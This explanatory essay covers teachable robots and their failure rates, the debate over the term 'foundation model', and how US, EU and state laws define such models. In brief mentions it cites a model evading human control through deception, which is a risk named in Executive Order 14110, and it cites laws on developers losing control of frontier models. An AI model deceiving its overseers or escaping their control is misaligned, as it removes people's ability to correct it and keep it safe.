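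Karamcheti later developed Vocal Sandbox, a robot system that people can teach without programming, with Jennifer Grannen and others. Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024) describes how it works. If a user asks for "the toy car" and the system doesn't know the object, it prompts the user to click on the car in a camera image. The user can define "pack" as picking up an object, going to the gift bag and letting go, and a language model turns this into code. To teach a movement such as a camera zoom, the user moves the arm by hand. In the team's demonstrations, people used the system to pack gift bags and film a stop-motion animation. This lowers the threshold in the interaction section's sense, though in two rather orderly settings. Grannen hoped to try it in a bakery and to adapt it for older and disabled people, who could teach it what "feed me the soup" means.

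The robot shows the user its plan, including the path of its arm, and waits for approval before moving. This preserves the user's agency and is a safety measure.

### Is 95% good enough?

In his August 2026 interview with Georgia Tech, Karamcheti argued that robots don't have to be nearly perfect before people use them. He said that going from 90% to 95% success takes much less data than going from 95% to 99%, where many companies are investing. If a person is always nearby, engineers can plan for the remaining failures and have the robot ask for help.

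A robot with a 95% success rate would call for help five times in 100 tasks, and one with a 99% rate would call once. Five short interruptions may be acceptable if they mean having a useful robot years earlier. The difference is larger for long jobs. If a job consists of ten such tasks and failures are independent, the first robot finishes without help about 60% of the time and the second about 90%.

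The calculation assumes that the robot detects every failure in time to ask for help. Some failures are easy to detect. Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026) describes a prototype delivery robot from Serve Robotics that asks a pedestrian to press the button at a crossing. The robot cannot press the button itself, and waiting causes no harm.

Some failures do harm before anyone can step in, and the person there to help is also within the robot's reach. When the policies tested by Fan and colleagues exceeded a force limit, the longest such spell in a run typically lasted 200 milliseconds or less, with little warning. People usually need about that long just to react to something they see. Failed runs were also more likely to break a safety rule (58%, against 22% of successful runs).

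Asking for help therefore suits slow failures, while fast ones need an automatic safeguard, such as a filter that brakes the arm. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes another, in which a humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees when a person comes near. With such safeguards, Karamcheti's case for 95% is persuasive for jobs where the usual failure is a dropped sock, but weak for carrying boiling water, where the kind of failure matters much more than the average rate.

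The Physical AI Safety Institute is less optimistic about early use in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026). It gives typical success rates of 80% to 90% in controlled tests, and expects consumers to reject robots that fail so often, since a failure can mean freezing, breaking something or hitting a person. It is more worried about later robots that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm. The institute was raising money for research on this problem, so it had a reason to stress the danger. Karamcheti also has commercial ties. His university profile gives his most recent industry post as Autonomy Research Lead at Walden Robotics, which builds wheeled humanoids for factories, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*.

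His condition that a person always be nearby may also be hard to meet, because he said in the same interview that he wanted robots to do more and learn more when he leaves the room. A robot working alone can still stop and wait, but nobody will be there to put out a fire.

### Risks the robotics section leaves out

The robotics section's discussion of safety is mainly about accidents. It does not discuss people who misuse robots on purpose, workers who lose their jobs to them, or privacy in the home. The Physical AI Safety Institute covers all three. It describes a home robot as a moving camera and microphone that has memorised the floor plan and the family's schedule. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude, while controlling a robot, photographed confidential material at a user's request. Robots often need to run their models on board to avoid delays, which makes it harder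 for the developer to stop someone from altering the models.

Household robots were still mostly a "pipe dream" in June 2026, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), so there is little experience of these risks in ordinary homes. The 2021 report also has separate sections on misuse and economics, and its computer vision section covers the privacy and surveillance risks that arise as models begin to use wearable and room sensors.

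## The dispute over the term foundation model

Bommasani and Liang wanted a name for unfinished models that other people build on, and they wanted people outside machine learning to understand it. Several prominent researchers objected within weeks, and the argument soon extended to what the models could do and how much attention they deserved.

### How Stanford chose the name

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang explain that they first considered existing terms. "Language model" left out models for images or proteins, and "self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" suggested to them that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues also rejected "general-purpose model" because it conveys that a model has many uses but not that it is unfinished.

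The group then considered less familiar names, including "inframodel", "polymodel", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". After several weeks of debate, the center held a tournament between the candidate names in which everyone there had a say. "Foundation model" won, though some members preferred others.

The Stanford report deliberately avoided "foundational", which would have implied that the models supply fundamental principles of AI. Bommasani and Liang point out that people talk about shaky foundations, but "shaky and foundational" sounds odd. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, Liang likewise said that the foundation is not the entire house and that existing foundations were shaky.

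Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the name to suggest stability, safety and security, which they could not yet attribute to the models. In Tech Monitor's *Foundation models may be future of AI. They're also deeply flawed*, Liang called a model that serves as the bedrock of AI systems an "aspirational idea". The word "foundation" therefore described both what developers were already doing with the models and how good the authors hoped the models would become. The authors mostly defended the first meaning, although critics were mostly attacking the second.

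Karamcheti's opinion of the term "foundation model" is not clear from the reply to the critics. Only Bommasani and Liang signed the reply. They thank him and 15 other people, including Chelsea Finn from the robotics section and Mina Lee from the interaction section, for comments on it, but he may not have agreed with what it said.

### Are the models castles in the air?

In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Jitendra Malik accepted the basic method. His group at Berkeley had helped pioneer it in 2014 with R-CNN, by fine-tuning a network trained to classify images so that it could find objects in photographs. He objected to the idea that large language models could be a template for all AI research, though he allowed that this might be a stronger claim than the Stanford authors intended.

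Malik believed that intelligence develops through sensing and acting in the world. A child learns what "heavy" means partly by trying to lift things, while a model trained only on text learns which words tend to appear near "heavy". He did not think AI had to copy a baby's development exactly, but he considered perception, action and common-sense physics important parts of AI, along with language connected to them. He called language models without that connection "castles in the air", though "quite useful" ones.

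Bommasani and Liang replied that foundation models can be grounded and that some already were. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT combined a language model with a network that models how physical objects change. Bommasani and Liang also referred readers to the report's vision and robotics sections.

CLIP and MERLOT connect words to what things look like, but they don't act on anything, and action was central to Malik's objection. The robotics section is about action, but in 2021 it could offer only limited support for the claim that a foundation model can be grounded. Karamcheti and his co-authors showed how someone might try to ground one, but they were describing models that did not exist yet, and they did not know which data would make them work. They largely agreed with Malik about the models that did exist, since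 they wrote that these would not be enough for robots.

Christopher Potts and his co-authors argue more directly in the report's section on understanding. They discuss a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which an agent called O intercepts messages between two people. O learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of the people, but it has never experienced anything in their world. Bender and Koller expect some situation to expose it eventually. For example, if one person asks how to free a jammed drawer, O may have no similar message to imitate.

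Potts and his co-authors accept this but change the experiment so that the messages also contain images, sounds and sensor readings. O could then learn which words go with which things. O might still have too little data, but they see no clear reason why it could never succeed. This argument supports the claim that a foundation model can be grounded, and it does not depend on anyone having built a good robot.

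Later robot models such as OpenVLA suggest that a model can learn first from text and then from physical action. Malik's description was fair for text-only models in 2021, but it does not apply to all foundation models.

### Does the name promise too much?

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis compared foundation models with a computer's operating system. Someone who writes a word processor can count on the operating system to save a file every time, but GPT-3 was much less dependable. They gave it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and in GPT-3's continuation the person drinks it and dies. They also cited the linguist Allyson Ettinger, who found that BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird".

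Bommasani and colleagues had admitted that they did not fully understand the quality of the foundation these models provide. Marcus and Davis asked why they then used the word "foundation" at all. Bommasani and Liang replied that foundations are not good by default, and that the name shows why outsiders should be able to inspect them.

The failures do not make the name wrong, since a foundation can be flawed. But a hospital manager who hears that a product is "built on a foundation model" will probably take this as a sign of quality rather than a reason to inspect it. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" encouraged that reading by using a word that suggests stability. Marcus and Davis have the better argument on this point.

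Marcus and Davis also accused the report of relying on "magical thinking". One of their examples is the claim that foundation models "raise the ceiling" for what users can do because the models can generate content and handle several kinds of input. They asked how a model would relate those kinds of input, such as pictures and words. The claim comes from a one-paragraph summary of the interaction section, so the full section is a fairer test of their criticism.

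Karamcheti and his five co-authors explain there how written prompts make applications easier to build, and they cite evidence that GPT-3 could already sort text when prompted this way. To show that more ambitious applications were becoming possible, they list existing tools that turn text into images, master music and complete computer code. They also predict that a business owner will be able to get a whole website from a simple description of a product.

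These examples were evidence that new kinds of interaction were possible. But the section does not explain how a network connects a picture with a sentence, so the complaint about a missing mechanism is correct for the ceiling. Calling the claim magical is less fair, because some of the tools were already in use.

Another of their examples holds up less well. It is the claim, from the summary of the reasoning section, that foundation models could help with searches in which the number of possible steps grows very quickly. The full section describes a mechanism for this, using the proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. A program could add any number of lines to the drawing, so it cannot try them all. Yuhuai Wu and his co-authors suggest that a model could learn which steps tend to work and propose a few good ones, such as the line that divides the top angle in half. They also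 cite researchers who were already using language models to prove theorems. Whether models can learn to link diagrams with equations is, they write, an open question.

Marcus and Davis also quote Judea Pearl, known for his work on causal reasoning, who asked what scientific principle would let foundation models escape the theoretical limits of methods that rely on data. For example, hospital records may show that people who take a certain medicine die more often, but this could be because doctors give it to the sickest patients. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" concedes in its interaction section that models trained on observed data "do not necessarily inform us about causality". A robot can partly get around this problem by turning a knob and checking whether the burner gets hot.

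Some of the criticism is out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use a database, so they would struggle to convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. Current models can look up the exchange rate and calculate the amount. Reliability is still a problem in robotics, where policies with high success rates often break safety rules in simulated tests.

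### Did the new name hide old criticism?

In December 2020, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Tech Brew that anyone who searched for "foundation model" would not find this history. She said the models already had a name and called the new one "an attempt at erasure".

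Bommasani and Liang answered that "foundation model" and "large language model" mean different things. Every large language model is a foundation model, but some models for images, speech and proteins are too. Tech Brew corrected an article that had implied all foundation models are language models. Bommasani and Liang admitted that earlier criticism might get lost and said that people who use the new term should draw attention to that criticism. They also argued that the name makes the criticism more serious, because a flaw in a foundation affects whatever rests on it.

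The report did not hide the criticism, as its opening paragraph cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper at the centre of the dispute at Google. But Whittaker was worried about people who would come across the new name without reading the report, and they would not see the citation. Her prediction depended on the new name replacing "large language model", but that is still the usual term for systems that work with text.

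Whittaker also disagreed with the Stanford group about computing power. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to pay for computers that academics could use. Whittaker warned that wider access could also increase the power of the few companies that control these resources. The proposal reduces this danger only if the computers are publicly owned, not rented from those companies.

### Did it make the technology seem inevitable?

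Participants at the center's first workshop discussed how companies, governments and universities could develop the models together. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposes that any future AI will need these models.

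Bommasani and Liang replied that the current path is not inevitable. They wanted developers to respect the people whose data they use, and they wanted large companies to have less control. They addressed how people should build the models more than whether people should build them.

In the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues gave a partial yes to Bender's question. They wrote that universities should help decide when certain actions, from preparing data to releasing a product, "should be strictly prohibited". They also treated building a model and deploying it as separate decisions, so researchers could study a model that nobody should deploy. But they described widespread deployment as "impending" and expected steady progress because there was so much money to be made. That forecast was reasonable and has proved right, but critics understandably felt that the main decision had already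 been made.

Bender also feared that exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Malik similarly wrote that, in his forty years in AI, researchers had invested too much in the current approach and been slow to notice the next big idea. He thought it made sense for large companies to invest in language models, but wanted universities to pursue many different ideas.

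In their reply, Bommasani and Liang said that everyone at the center also did research unrelated to foundation models or even at odds with them. They added that the methods can complement one another. For example, a program with explicit rules about how objects cast shadows might have to work out which object cast a particular shadow. Checking every possible object would take too long, but a foundation model could quickly suggest a few likely ones for the program to check against its rules.

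Some safety filters for robots now combine a learned world model with a reachability calculation, which supports the claim that the methods are compatible. This does not address Bender's worry about resources, because two methods can work well together while one of them gets nearly all the money. Bommasani and Liang gave no figures on funding or hiring that would resolve that question.

### The term in robotics and law

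Roboticists soon adopted the term. Two 2023 surveys used it in their titles, *Foundation Models in Robotics* by Firoozi and colleagues and *Toward General-Purpose Robots via Foundation Models* by Hu and colleagues. Both cover image models and robot policies as well as language models, so "language model" would have been too narrow a term, as the Stanford group had argued.

The term also entered American law, but lawmakers needed tests that a company could apply. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It introduced the "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards for users. The NTIA, a US government agency, noted that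 AI researchers used "foundation model" more broadly, without the size requirement.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new order left the term undefined and gave agencies 60 days to define it based on a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence.

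The European Union chose the term "general-purpose AI model", which is close to a name the Stanford group had rejected, and defined it in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act. California kept "foundation model" in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), and New York copied California's three conditions word for word in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

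| | Training | What the model must be like |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 report | Broad data, generally with self-supervision | Adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| EU AI Act | No fixed method; self-supervision on a large amount of data is mentioned as one case | Significantly general, competent at a wide range of tasks, and usable in many other systems |
| California and New York | A broad data set | Designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |

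The European definition differs most from the report's because it requires a model to be competent already, while the report's requires only that people can adapt it. The California and New York definitions keep the adaptability requirement but add one for general output, which the report does not mention.

OpenVLA fits the report's definition because it builds on models trained on broad data and other developers can fine-tune it for new tasks. The section on understanding uses a stricter definition that requires self-supervision. OpenVLA fits that definition less clearly, because it learned to control robots by copying movements that people had demonstrated.

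The condition in California's law that is difficult to apply to OpenVLA is generality of output. OpenVLA produces only arm movements, but these can accomplish many different tasks, so a lawyer could argue either way. The law does not exclude robots as such, since it defines AI models as systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments".

The question hardly matters in practice for OpenVLA, because California's main duties apply only to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter language model inside OpenVLA, on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² calculations. California's threshold is about 1,200 times higher, and the later training on robot data adds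 far too little to reach it.

The EU's threshold is much lower. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. OpenVLA is near the training threshold, but it is meant to output movement, so it probably doesn't qualify. A robot model that also predicts video, such as NVIDIA's GR00T 2, is more likely to qualify, even if it does the same household jobs.

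The test has exceptions, and it does not bind the courts. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) quotes a passage of the Act that counts models as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The language model inside OpenVLA meets that description. But a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for robots does not usually take on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider, because the Commission's guidelines apply those duties only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

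Whether a developer has to report an injury can therefore depend more on the size of the model than on the harm a robot does. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and the model injures someone, California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, and New York will require one within 72 hours. Neither law requires a report if a smaller model causes the same injury.
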